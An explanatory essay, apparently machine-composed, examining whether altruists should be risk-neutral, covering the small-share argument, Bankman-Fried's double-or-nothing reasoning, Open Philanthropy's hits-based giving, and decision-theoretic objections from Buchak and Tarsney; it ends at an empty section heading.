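# Should altruists be risk-neutral? The small-share argument and hits-based giving

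## Why a small share of total welfare is said to make altruists risk-neutral

Altruistic risk neutrality is the view that people trying to do good should choose whatever does the most good on average, even when that choice will probably fail. Most of its supporters belong to effective altruism, a movement of donors, researchers and workers who try to find the most effective ways to help others. The view has influenced which careers people in the movement choose, how they invest money they plan to give away, and which projects large grantmakers fund. The best-known argument for it is that one person's good works add very little to the world's total welfare, and when an addition is small enough, the spread of possible results hardly matters.

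### Caution with money, and the second life saved

An option's expected value is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. *Be more ambitious*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compares a 10% chance of saving 200 lives with a 90% chance of saving 10. The expected values are 20 lives and 9 lives. A risk-neutral person ranks options by expected value alone, so they choose the first option, even though it saves nobody nine times in ten. When two options have the same expected value, a risk-averse person prefers the one whose possible values are less spread out. For example, *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes someone who would rather have $100 for sure than an even chance of $50 or $150.

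Most people are sensibly risk-averse with their own money, because each extra dollar does them less good than the one before. 80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup?* (2012), an early statement of the altruist's case by Carl Shulman, shows how much this matters for a would-be founder, using Robert Hall and Susan Woodward's data on thousands of American start-ups with venture capital. In two thirds of the companies, the founders' shares ended up worth less than $1 million, but a few huge successes raised the average to $9.2 million per founding team. Hall and Woodward calculated the guaranteed sum that people with different degrees of risk aversion would value as much as that gamble. For someone who values wealth logarithmically, so that each doubling is worth the same, it was $2.0 million. For more cautious people, it was $0.9 million or $0.6 million.

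Shulman argued that this discount applies to the founder's own consumption and mostly disappears for money the founder gives away. A tenth pair of shoes is of little use, but a tenth donation vaccinates a tenth child, who needs the vaccine as much as the first child did. So a donor can often value a gift of $1,000 the same as a one-in-ten chance of giving $10,000, if the gifts stay small relative to the cause. Tomasik (2013), in an essay on when altruists should be financially risk-averse, similarly argues that sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, even if the donor does not feel ten times as pleased.

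This removes one reason for caution, the diminishing usefulness of money to its owner, but another remains. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Risk aversion* distinguishes the economist's risk aversion about money from a "pure" kind, in which someone prefers the safer option even after counting every outcome in units of what they ultimately care about. A person could agree that every life counts equally and still think that extra welfare matters more in a world that has turned out badly than in one that has turned out well. That person is risk-averse about total welfare. The small-share argument is aimed at such people, and its conclusion is that they should still be nearly risk-neutral about their own impact.

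### The small-share argument in symbols

Let W be total welfare without the altruist's project, and let V(W) be the value that a risk-averse person puts on that total. V rises with W but flattens as it rises (it is concave). The project adds a random amount X, with mean μ and variance σ². Expanding V around W + μ gives

E[V(W + X)] ≈ V(W + μ) + ½ σ² V″(W + μ).

The term in V′ drops out because deviations from the mean average to zero. Now let c be the certainty equivalent, the sure gain that this person would find exactly as good as the gamble. For a sure gain of c,

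V(W + c) ≈ V(W + μ) − (μ − c) V′(W + μ).

Setting the two equal and solving for the gap between the average gain and its certainty equivalent,

μ − c ≈ ½ σ² × A, where A = −V″/V′.

This gap is the penalty for risk, and it equals half the variance times A, the curvature of V. Economists call A the Arrow–Pratt measure. The textbook chapter *13.4 Risk Aversion* derives the same formula for money, as an approximation that is good only when the variance is small. Since μ is tiny compared with W, we can use the curvature at W. If V is logarithmic, A is 1/W and the penalty is σ²/(2W). The penalty therefore shrinks as the world grows, while the expected gain stays the same.

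Suppose the choice is between a sure gain of 9 units of welfare and a 10% chance of gaining 100. The gamble has a mean of 10 and a variance of 900. If value is logarithmic in total welfare, the risk penalty is 0.00045 when the total is 1,000,000, so the gamble is worth about 9.99955 and is better than the sure 9. When the total is 100, the gamble is worth only about 7.2, so the sure gain is better. (The formula would give 5.5 instead of the exact 7.2, because it is accurate only for gambles that are small relative to the total.) The two options are equally good at a total of about 390, where the prize is roughly a quarter of the total.

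Greater risk aversion changes little at the larger scale. In the usual family of curves, a single number measures risk aversion. It is 1 for logarithmic value, and it was 3 for Hall and Woodward's most cautious founder. Someone in the world of 1,000,000 would prefer the sure 9 only if their number were above 2,000.

The argument holds only if the payoff is small relative to total welfare in every possible outcome. A small average payoff is not enough. Suppose a bet offers a one-in-a-million chance of adding 10,000,000 units to the world of 1,000,000. The expected gain is again 10 units, but under logarithmic value the bet is worth only about 2.4, because winning would multiply total welfare by eleven.

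The payoff must also be independent of how the rest of the world goes. When W is itself uncertain and X is small, the project changes expected value by approximately

E[V′(W) X] = E[V′(W)] E[X] + Cov(V′(W), X).

Under independence, the covariance is zero and only the expected gain remains. Without independence, the covariance still matters for small projects, because it shrinks in proportion to the expected gain. Suppose total welfare will be either 500,000 or 1,500,000 units, with equal probability, and a project adds 20 units in one case and nothing in the other. Its expected gain is 10 units either way. Under logarithmic value, the project is worth as much as a sure gain of 5 units if it works in the good case, and 15 if it works in the bad one. So a risk-averse altruist, however small their contribution, has reason to give more weight to projects that work when things go badly and less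 to those that work only when things go well.

The argument has a close precedent in economics. In 1970 Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved that a government can judge a risky public project by its expected return alone if it spreads the return over enough taxpayers. Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977), gave a shorter proof similar to the reasoning above. As the population grows, each person's share of the project shrinks towards nothing, so the share can be valued at the person's marginal utility at their existing income. If that income is independent of the project, the person's expected gain is their expected marginal utility times the share's expected return, so the project makes them better off exactly when its expected return is positive. Foldes and Rees thought that the conditions rarely hold. Returns on infrastructure and basic industry move with national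 income, and taxes create further links between a project and people's other income. The theorem also fails for public goods, whose benefit to each person does not shrink as the population grows. The altruist's counterpart to a public good is a project that would raise or lower everyone's welfare by some percentage. Its effect grows in proportion to total welfare, so a larger total does not make it a smaller share.

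### A donation as a small share of a cause's funding

Most of the practical advice on investing and careers depends on a different ratio, one donor's gifts to all the money going to a cause. Here the risk is in money, and the concave curve relates impact to the cause's total funding. Impact rises with funding but flattens because the best opportunities get funded first. The same derivation applies with the cause's funding in place of W, so a donor who supplies a small part of that funding should be nearly risk-neutral about dollars.

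Both arguments are needed, because the funding argument connects dollars to impact and the small-share argument connects impact to the value of the world. The EA Forum entry combines them to conclude that, because returns to altruistic money diminish slowly, altruists should be roughly risk-neutral overall unless the right decision theory permits pure risk aversion, as the philosopher Lara Buchak's does.

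How small the share must be depends on the charity. Tomasik's safe example was Vegan Outreach, which then had a budget of about $1 million. Gifts of up to a few hundred thousand dollars would do good there roughly in proportion to their size, though returns would still diminish slightly because leafleters visit the best campuses first. Tomasik recommended the opposite attitude for a new charity with a handful of backers, since the first money decides whether the project exists and later money does much less good.

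A more general objection, which Tomasik credits to Paul Christiano, is that charitable giving rises and falls with wealth, so charities have plenty of money when the stock market does well and too little when it does badly. A donor whose portfolio has just risen sharply will usually find that other donors' portfolios have too, and that the best opportunities are already funded. Tomasik reports that during the financial crisis, in 2008–2009, the market fell by 38%, donations to Yale by 28% and individual donations to MIT by 32%.

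Being a small donor does not protect against this. Suppose a hundred donors with $1 million each support one cause, and the good done rises with the square root of total funding, so that four times the money does twice the good. Each donor can keep the million or bet it on a fair coin flip that returns $2 million or nothing. If every donor flips a separate coin, the risk is as bad for the cause as losing about $250,000 of its $100 million. If they all bet on the same coin, the cause gets either $200 million or nothing, which is worth as much as a certain $50 million. Each donor starts with 1% of the money and takes the same personal risk in both cases. Investing in the stock market is much closer to betting on the shared coin than on separate ones.

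Small donors can ignore risk that is peculiar to themselves. The main example is founding a company, since much depends on whether its product sells and its team stays together. But start-ups also tend to boom and fail with the wider market. A community full of founders therefore takes on much shared risk, and its members without companies have some reason to hold safer investments to balance it. Tomasik adds that two altruists who are each considering a start-up should join separate ones. If each company has a 3% chance of yielding $10 million and money beyond the first $10 million is worth much less, joining separate companies nearly doubles the chance of getting that first $10 million.

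How much caution this justifies depends on an empirical question, how fast returns fall across a whole cause. Tomasik doubted that the effect was large, arguing that a charity's usefulness per dollar declines far more slowly than a person's happiness per dollar. He concluded that altruists should be much more risk-neutral than ordinary investors. That seems right for a cause with many places to put money, but it is less convincing for a narrow field where a few wealthy people supply most of the funds.

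The funding argument also fails when the sums are very large. Tomasik guessed that $1 billion would do at most 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million, because nobody can find and supervise hundreds of excellent charities as carefully as one. In *Be more ambitious*, 80,000 Hours says that giving up a sure $2 million of donations for a 20% chance of $20 million seems reasonable, but that giving up a sure $2 billion for a 20% chance of $10 billion is not obviously a good idea. This comparison shows less than it seems to, because the smaller gamble doubles the expected sum and the larger one leaves it unchanged. Even slightly diminishing returns would make the larger gamble worse than the sure sum.

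### Bankman-Fried and the double-or-nothing bet

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, took this reasoning furthest in public. He had a fortune in the tens of billions of dollars and said he would give nearly all of it away. In an interview released in April 2022, he told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that good done has no diminishing returns; in his words, "more good is more good." Money might have diminishing returns, but he thought a donor would risk running out of good uses for it only at $100 billion or more, since fighting a single tropical disease can absorb a billion dollars a year. He gave FTX a 20% chance of success when he founded it, but thought the prize was large enough to make up for the odds. Wiblin suggested that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an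 altruist, and Bankman-Fried agreed. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he also accepted that this reasoning implies people trying to help the world would be over-represented among the most successful "and maybe least successful."

FTX collapsed that November. 80,000 Hours put a notice above the interview transcript withdrawing its endorsement of Bankman-Fried as a model, and Wiblin (2022), in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, took back the suggestion that risk neutrality about dollars is sound at that scale. Wiblin's pair of choices is better matched than the one in *Be more ambitious*, because only the scale changes. Between a sure $1 million and a 10% chance of $15 million for charity, Wiblin would gamble, because $15 million spread over some years would add less than 1% to the funding of the relevant fields. Between a sure $1 billion and a 10% chance of $15 billion,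 Wiblin leans towards the sure sum, because $15 billion would multiply the money available in the neglected areas Bankman-Fried cared most about by two to five, and the last grant would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first.

A commenter replied that the gamble was still worth taking. The commenter roughly estimated that refusing it makes sense only if an extra $15 billion would cut the good done by a marginal dollar to a third or less, and thought donors could find ways to spend that much without so steep a fall. Wiblin granted that there was a plausible case for either choice. They disagree about how quickly returns diminish, and neither defends the claim that returns are flat into the billions.

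The $10 billion coin flip fails for a simpler reason. It offers no gain in expected dollars, so even slightly diminishing returns make it a bad bet. Wiblin adds that the coin-flip picture leaves out other considerations. Donors' fortunes rise and fall together, and a foundation that loses everything leaves things worse than zero, because people have built organizations and careers on the expectation of its money. At FTX the losses also fell on customers, whose deposits had gone into risky investments. Wiblin calls that immoral and perhaps criminal, and the small-share argument does not address staking other people's money without their consent.

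In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen had put a purer case to Bankman-Fried that involved no money. According to the transcript of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), Cowen asked whether a Benthamite (a utilitarian who, like Jeremy Bentham, adds up everyone's happiness) should be risk-neutral about social welfare. "Yes, that I feel very strongly about," Bankman-Fried said. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth "out somewhere else" and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it, and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried first wanted to know that the two Earths would be in "noninteracting universes," since otherwise the people of one might eventually have settled the other anyway and the copy would add less than it seemed to. Given that assumption, he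 did not turn the game down. Cowen objected that repeated play would "St. Petersburg paradox" him into nonexistence, referring to an old puzzle about a coin game that has infinite expected winnings but that nobody would pay much to enter. Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence."

Both of them were right about the arithmetic. Each round multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.51 to the tenth power, or 0.12%. Surviving would leave 1,024 Earths, but a single loss would leave nothing. Two years after the exchange, at Bankman-Fried's sentencing in March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan described him as willing to flip a coin on whether life on Earth continues. Cowen (2024) set the exchange beside Kaplan's words in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*.

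The small-share argument does not support playing Cowen's game, because it requires the payoff to be small relative to total welfare, and here the stake is W itself. Someone who values total welfare logarithmically would refuse at any odds short of certainty, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Someone with a gentler square-root curve would want at least a 71% chance of winning to play once. Both would still take the 10% chance of 100 over the sure 9 in a world of 1,000,000. To accept Cowen's game at 51%, a person has to value total welfare almost linearly, from zero up to any number of Earths. Bankman-Fried held that view on utilitarian grounds, and anyone who holds it is risk-neutral about bets of every size and does not need the small-share argument.

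## Hits-based giving: funding projects that will probably fail

A large grantmaker can apply risk neutrality to hundreds of separate bets, none big enough to ruin it. Open Philanthropy, for example, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who led it at the time, wrote in *Hits-based giving* (2016) that it would support work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. He suspected that much of the best philanthropy fails, and that a few enormous successes make up for the rest.

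The essay compares two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a risk-neutral funder is indifferent between them. Karnofsky accepted this and said Open Philanthropy had no fundamental preference for risky or safe giving.

The comparison depends heavily on the odds. If the true chance of success is 5%, the long shot prevents 250 deaths on average and is half as good as the sure grant. So a funder who prefers long shots needs some reason to think the available ones have higher expected value than the available safe grants.

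### Why long shots might do more good on average

Karnofsky began with historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields in poor countries, which many people think set off the Green Revolution. The essay quotes Wikipedia's figure of over a billion people saved from starvation. Katharine McCormick alone paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, according to a history by Jonathan Eig. Conservative donors spent heavily on legal projects whose success nobody could predict, and Steven Teles argues that they profoundly changed the American legal profession. A funder with one such success and many failures would still have done a great deal of good per dollar.

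Success stories don't show how many similar grants came to nothing. Karnofsky conceded in a footnote that survivorship bias was possible, but argued that the pool was small, since a short list of the prominent philanthropists interested in each issue would probably have included these donors. This only partly answers the worry, because Karnofsky picked the issues knowing how they had turned out, and a foundation like Rockefeller makes many grants, all of which belong in the calculation.

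Wildeford (2016) proposed a better test in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* Researchers would add up the good done by the largest successes of the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, then divide by everything those foundations spent. Wildeford offered $1,500 for the answer, and later $2,000. By August 2017 the project had stalled because most foundations had no public digital grant records, and most existing records began after 2000.

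Wildeford also worried that a funder with poor judgment would in effect give at random. Suppose that one grant in a hundred prevents 20,000 deaths and the rest prevent none. A funder who picks blindly prevents 200 deaths per grant on average, fewer than the sure 500, while one who picks a winner one time in 25 prevents 800. Skewed results therefore favor long shots only if the funder has some skill at choosing them.

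Karnofsky also argues that philanthropists are freer to risk failure. They have less money than governments, but they do not have to make a profit or justify their work to a wide public. 80,000 Hours describes an official who funds programs that each have a 10% chance of an amazing result. After five failures the official will probably lose the job, while a success might bring a modest raise. Five such programs will all fail 59% of the time, so a sensible official leaves these good bets unfunded.

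How often this happens is unclear. 80,000 Hours has only an impression that people trying to do good are too cautious, and it describes one group that was not cautious enough. More than 75% of players in the top division of American college basketball expected to turn professional, but 2% did. Other funders may also have rejected a project for good reasons, and Karnofsky warned that a funder who understands a field only superficially will tend to fund such projects.

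The essay's remaining argument is an analogy with venture capital, where a few investments earn most of the returns. The start-up data in Shulman's article are consistent with this pattern. But venture investors can eventually measure each company's return in dollars, and charitable funders have no comparable measure. A commenter on Wildeford's post suggested another difference, which is that prestigious venture firms may do well without much research because they attract the most promising founders.

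### The Howard Hughes study

The most careful evidence on tolerating failure comes from biomedical science. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main agency for funding medical research, to support three projects. The reviewers liked two but urged him to drop the third, an attempt to target particular genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and shared a Nobel Prize in 2007 for the resulting work. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) opens with this story and then tests whether a more patient funder gets more breakthroughs.

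Their patient funder is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit. It funds people instead of projects, usually for five years at a time. Its first review is lenient, and anyone it drops gets two more years of money. A typical NIH grant pays for one defined project for three to five years, and a scientist whose project fails has trouble renewing the grant. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still needed outside grants, especially from the NIH. Removing people without a close counterpart in the other group left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They then weighted the prize winners to resemble the HHMI scientists in career stage, earlier successes and NIH funding, and compared how each group's output changed.

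HHMI appointment raised the number of papers scientists published by 39%, those among the most-cited 5% by 55%, and those among the most-cited 1% by 97%. The gains appeared only after four or five years. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues interpret the extra flops as a sign of riskier research, but much of the increase comes from publishing more papers of every kind. In the estimates that can be compared directly, total output rose by about a quarter and flops by about a third, so flops made up only a slightly larger share of their papers. The HHMI scientists also moved further from their old topics and worked on newer ones, which is better evidence of exploration.

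HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to branch out. It also gave them generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than the NIH group. Azoulay and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for less exceptional scientists, and that HHMI's detailed feedback would be hard to provide on a larger scale. Because HHMI looks for people who have already had a big success, the study gives grantmakers much more reason to offer proven scientists time and freedom than to bet on untested ideas.

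### What the approach gives up, and what replaces it

Karnofsky rejected any rule that would systematically discourage the biggest successes imaginable. That excludes several rules that suit GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, which recommends programs with strong evidence behind them. Good evidence usually takes sustained, expensive work to produce, so a funder who insists on it will mostly back ideas that others have already explored. Insisting on a high chance of success has the same effect. Deferring to experts would rule out early work that might change expert opinion, and avoiding controversy would have ruled out funding the development of the contraceptive pill.

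Karnofsky also did not expect staff to justify every grant fully in writing, because he feared that this requirement would lead them to avoid good projects that were complicated to justify. At Open Philanthropy, staff argued for a grant internally, and other staff wrote the public explanation after decision-makers had approved the basic ideas.

The most questionable concession was allowing conflicts of interest. Karnofsky shared a house with friends from effective altruism and thought Open Philanthropy could miss some of its best ideas if it barred friends from giving advice or seeking grants. Staff had to tell decision-makers about relevant ties, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues without such ties. But since August 2017, Open Philanthropy has not written publicly about its staff's personal relationships with grantees.

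Loosening these rules aggravates a problem that affects any funder who picks the most promising proposals. The proposals at the top of a ranking are there partly because they are good and partly because someone overestimated them. 80,000 Hours concedes that high-upside options will probably look worse on further investigation. In the simplest model, where true values and errors both follow bell curves,

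best guess = average + k × (estimate − average),

where k is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the true values plus that of the errors. Suppose the average grant in a field prevents 100 deaths and staff estimate that an exciting one would prevent 900. If the errors vary as much as the true values, k is ½ and the best guess is 500. For a proven program k is close to 1, and the estimate needs little correction. So a long shot that only matches a proven program on paper is probably worse.

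The correction is smaller if true impact is very skewed and the errors are not. But staff can easily be wrong by a factor of ten about a long shot's odds, which makes the errors skewed as well. Friendship also biases estimates of friends' projects upward, and funding more of those projects does not average out the bias.

In place of the discarded rules, Karnofsky proposed choosing causes by their importance, neglectedness (how little attention others give them) and tractability (how feasible progress is). Staff should consider the best and worst plausible results of a grant. They should know a field deeply or build trust with someone who does, and then support strong leaders with few conditions. Few people should make the decisions, since a compromise among many is usually defensible but rarely extraordinary. In 2016 Karnofsky and Tuna approved each grant, but they hoped eventually to leave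 most choices in a field to one specialist, such as Lewis Bollard in farm animal welfare.

Karnofsky admitted that this approach could look arrogant and that there was a real risk it would be. His safeguards were to state doubts openly, to study the case against his own ideas, and to avoid deception, coercion and other breaches of everyday ethics. Using customers' deposits as FTX did would be such a breach, whatever the expected value.

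### Limiting downsides before pursuing upsides

80,000 Hours' career advice puts more weight on possible harm. Benjamin Todd's rule is "limit downsides, then target upsides." A person choosing a career imagines how each path might turn out in the best 5% or 10% of cases and in the worst 10%. They change or discard any path that could badly damage the world or their own life, then seriously consider the remaining path with the best upside. Bill Gates, for example, made sure he could return to Harvard if Microsoft failed. Savings, health and a good reputation also have altruistic value because they let someone try again.

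Discarding every path that could do serious harm is stricter than risk neutrality, which would let a large enough chance of benefit outweigh the harm. Todd defends the stricter rule on moral and practical grounds. Karnofsky used the worst case more flexibly, to decide how cautious to be and how much to investigate. Some check on harm is needed because harms can be as skewed as benefits. Karnofsky chose the historical examples for the size of their effects, without judging whether those effects were good. A critic of the conservative legal movement, for example, would count its success as a large loss.

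Choosing by the best upside can also go wrong. Suppose one path has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does nothing, while another has a 10% chance of doing 80 units and otherwise does 15. The rule favors the first path, even though its expected value is 10 units and the second's is 21.5. The rule works only when almost all the expected value lies in the best outcomes.

### Telling bad luck from bad judgment

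A funder who expects to fail nine times in ten can explain away a long run of failures. In Karnofsky's example, each hit prevents 5,000 deaths. If a funder makes 20 such grants, the chance of exactly one hit is 27% if the true hit rate is 10%, and 38% if it is 5%. That result barely helps to distinguish the two rates, although a funder with the lower rate would do twice as much good by choosing the sure grants. If hits were rarer, judging the hit rate would take far longer. Forecasts could help, but Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that forecasts for ten or more years ahead are often too vague to score.

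Open Philanthropy did check its shorter-term forecasts. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions about grants and scored 743 of them. The average Brier score was 0.217, where 0 is perfect foresight and 0.25 is the score for always saying 50%. Staff had a fairly good sense of their own uncertainty but were not very good at telling which events would happen. Predictions they gave a 10% chance or less (6% on average) came true 12% of the time. Those they gave more than a 90% chance came true only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight. Staff usually scored their own predictions, and many concerned milestones such as hiring, so the results don't measure how many grants became hits.

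The organization took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, admitted to having struggled for years to describe its track record clearly. Berger then listed five "biggest wins":

- proven health programs that have saved more than 100,000 lives
- late-stage trials of the R21 malaria vaccine
- early support for the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement for more housing
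- early funding of AI safety
- better conditions for more than 3 billion farm animals

Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* says the organization has investigated more than 5,000 grants since 2012. Berger gave no hit rate, so we can't judge these wins against that total. The health programs were never long shots. Berger also says that Katharine Collins, who co-invented the malaria vaccine as a graduate student, deserves much more credit for it than the later funding.

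Funding for housing reform fits the theory better. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Berger describes a grant that let Brian Hanlon, a Forest Service employee and volunteer campaigner, work on the issue full-time. Hanlon went on to found California YIMBY, which helped win a 2025 state law allowing apartment buildings near frequent public transport. The law could lead to hundreds of thousands of homes, though most have not been built yet.

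The grants a funder was excited about beforehand are a useful check on a list of wins drawn up afterwards. When asked in *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)* about exciting grants the audience might not know, Karnofsky named fellowships for AI researchers, a universal antiviral drug, gene drives against malaria and a treatment for sepsis. None of the three medical projects is among Berger's five wins, though they may still succeed, since such research can take decades. Tuna, interviewed for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, acknowledged that some science grants had stalled or produced little. She also regretted that the organization had been too cautious about lead poisoning. It identified lead poisoning as a promising cause in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it waited for more data.

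The organization is now close to the indifference in Karnofsky's example. Berger once expected the best grants to be either proven programs, which allow quick learning, or long shots with enormous upside, and thought funders should avoid the middle. He now thinks high-impact grants exist at every level of risk, including in policy advocacy and scientific research. Tuna likewise denies any "inherent bias towards high-risk giving." In 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's evidence-backed recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had directed to all causes in 2025.

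## Objections from views that permit risk aversion

Many donors prefer a proven health charity to a long shot because they want to be sure their own money does some good. The small-share argument gives them no reason to change, because they are cautious about their own contribution and the size of total welfare does not matter to them.

### The donor who wants to be sure of doing some good

Greaves and colleagues call this attitude difference-making risk aversion. They describe a donor with $1,000 who thinks that each of two health charities has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. One charity has a slightly higher expected value, so a risk-neutral donor would give it all the money. Splitting the money slightly lowers the expected value, but if the charities succeed or fail independently, it also cuts the chance of achieving nothing from 50% to 25%.

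Their main argument against this attitude is an example called "Swap and sweeten". Someone will flip a fair coin, and the goodness of the world depends on how it lands and what the donor does:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x |

Option A adds 10 units however the coin lands. Option B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails. If x is small, a donor who is risk-averse about the difference they make will choose A. For example, a donor who values that difference by its square root will choose A for any x below 20. (Greaves and colleagues put the limit at 2.5, which seems to be a slip.)

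But A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, while B gives it an even chance of 10 or 20 + x. B is at least as likely as A to reach any level of goodness, and more likely to exceed 20, so B stochastically dominates A. At x = 19, the donor turns down an even chance of 10 or 39 for the world in favor of an even chance of 10 or 20, to be certain of having helped.

Risk aversion can also lead a group to a worse outcome. Suppose two donors can each either save two lives for certain, with a small harmful side effect, or take an even chance of saving four lives or none. The two risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both donors take the risk, they are certain to save four lives in total, the same number as if both play safe, but without the side effects.

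Greaves and colleagues conclude that difference-making risk aversion cannot come purely from benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better, but they do not claim that it is always wrong. A donor may want a meaningful life and feel that a life spent on failed long shots was wasted, or may think that compassion or justice favors people who are ill now. They doubt that the appeal to meaning works for donors who hoped to find meaning through benevolence, since the cautious choice is the less benevolent one. Their argument is strong against donors who say they want to do the most good, but weak against donors who openly care about their own achievements. It is also not an argument against being cautious about total welfare.

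### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The small-share argument rests on the assumption that risk aversion comes from valuing extra welfare less as the total rises. Buchak's theory allows another source, which Pettigrew (2022) illustrates in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* with a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species, however many she has already seen. She is certain to see 49 new species at one nature reserve, and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. The second reserve has the higher expected value, but choosing the first seems reasonable, and diminishing pleasure cannot explain why.

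Risk-weighted expected utility permits her choice. List an option's possible values from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ, and let pₖ be the probability of getting at least uₖ. Then

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², improvements get less weight than their probability and bad outcomes get more. Buchak calls people with this kind of function risk-avoidant. With r(p) = p², the birdwatcher values the riskier reserve at 25 species, so she chooses the sure 49.

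The earlier choice was between a sure gain of 9 units of welfare and a 10% chance of 100. If we know that total welfare will otherwise be W, then with r(p) = p² the sure gain has a value of W + 9 and the gamble has a value of W + 0.01 × 100, or W + 1. The gamble is worth 1 unit whether the world contains a hundred units or a trillion, so the small-share argument fails. Under that argument, halving a gamble's stakes cuts the risk penalty to a quarter, so small gambles have almost no penalty. Under Buchak's theory with a known background, halving the stakes only halves the penalty, which stays the same proportion of the gain.

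### How background uncertainty restores near-neutrality

In reality nobody knows how good the world will be apart from their own choice, and this background uncertainty changes the result. Let G(x) be the probability that total welfare without the project is at least x, and let f(x) be the corresponding probability density. A small project X, independent of everything else, raises the chance of reaching x by about f(x)E[X]. If r is smooth, the risk-weighted value of the world therefore rises by about

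E[X] ∫ r′(G(x)) f(x) dx = E[X] × (r(1) − r(0)) = E[X].

So the project is worth roughly its expected value, whatever the risk function is. When W was certain, success always produced the best possible world, where improvements get the least weight. When W could fall anywhere in a wide range, success may come in a good world, where it counts for less than its probability, or in a bad one, where it counts for more. These weights average to one across the possible worlds.

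If uncertainty about the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 units, someone with r(p) = p² values the 10% chance of 100 at about 9.75 and so prefers it to the sure 9. They prefer the sure 9 only if the standard deviation is below about 250 units, which is 0.025% of the total in a world of 1,000,000 units.

Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proves a stronger result. It assumes only that nobody should choose a stochastically dominated option, a rule that almost all decision theorists accept and Buchak's theory satisfies, so it does not depend on any particular attitude to risk. Tarsney's simplest example compares doing nothing with a gamble that has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Neither option dominates when considered alone, but this can change if we are uncertain about the background total, which is the value in the world that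 our choice doesn't affect. Counting each life as one unit, the gamble can lift the world to some level x if the background is up to 2 units below x, and can drop it below x if the background is less than 1 unit above. If the background density never changes by more than a factor of two within 3 units, the first range always contains more probability than the second. The gamble then gives a better chance of reaching every level x, so it dominates doing nothing.

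Under Tarsney's general theorem, a gamble stochastically dominates the alternative if its expected upside divided by its expected downside, both measured against the alternative, is greater than the largest factor by which the background density changes across the range of possible payoffs. For a 10% chance of 100 against a sure 9, the upside is 0.1 × 91 = 9.1 and the downside is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, a ratio of 1.12. A background that falls away exponentially on both sides, with its middle half spanning 1,200 units, is wide enough to keep the change in density below that ratio. Everyone who respects stochastic dominance must then take the gamble, however risk-averse they are.

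The theorem requires the background value to be independent of the choice and of the project's payoff, and total value to be the sum of background and payoff. The background density must also have what Tarsney calls large tails, which in practice means it falls no faster than exponentially. A bell curve falls too fast, so it can bring someone with Buchak's preferences close to neutrality without making the gamble dominant. Tarsney thinks anyone who cares about the total value in the world should have background uncertainty that is wide enough and has large enough tails.

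These results are harder to apply to bets on preventing human extinction, because such bets combine a tiny probability with a vast payoff. Suppose we compare a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous success with a sure gain of 9. The long shot can raise the chance of reaching any given level of welfare by at most one in a billion, however large its payoff. The sure gain raises that chance by the probability that the background lies within 9 units below the level. So the long shot can dominate only if almost no 9-unit stretch of the background holds more than a billionth of the probability, which requires a background at least about nine billion units wide. Our uncertainty about total welfare may be that wide, but if the chance of success were a thousand times smaller, the required width would be a thousand times greater. Tarsney counts this as an advantage, since it lets people decline extreme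 long shots without giving up ordinary good bets.

The small-share argument's independence assumption is also a problem. Much of the background uncertainty about total welfare comes from whether humanity survives and how well its future goes. Preventing extinction changes that background, so we cannot treat its effect as a small, independent addition.

### Insurance, lottery tickets and unknown probabilities

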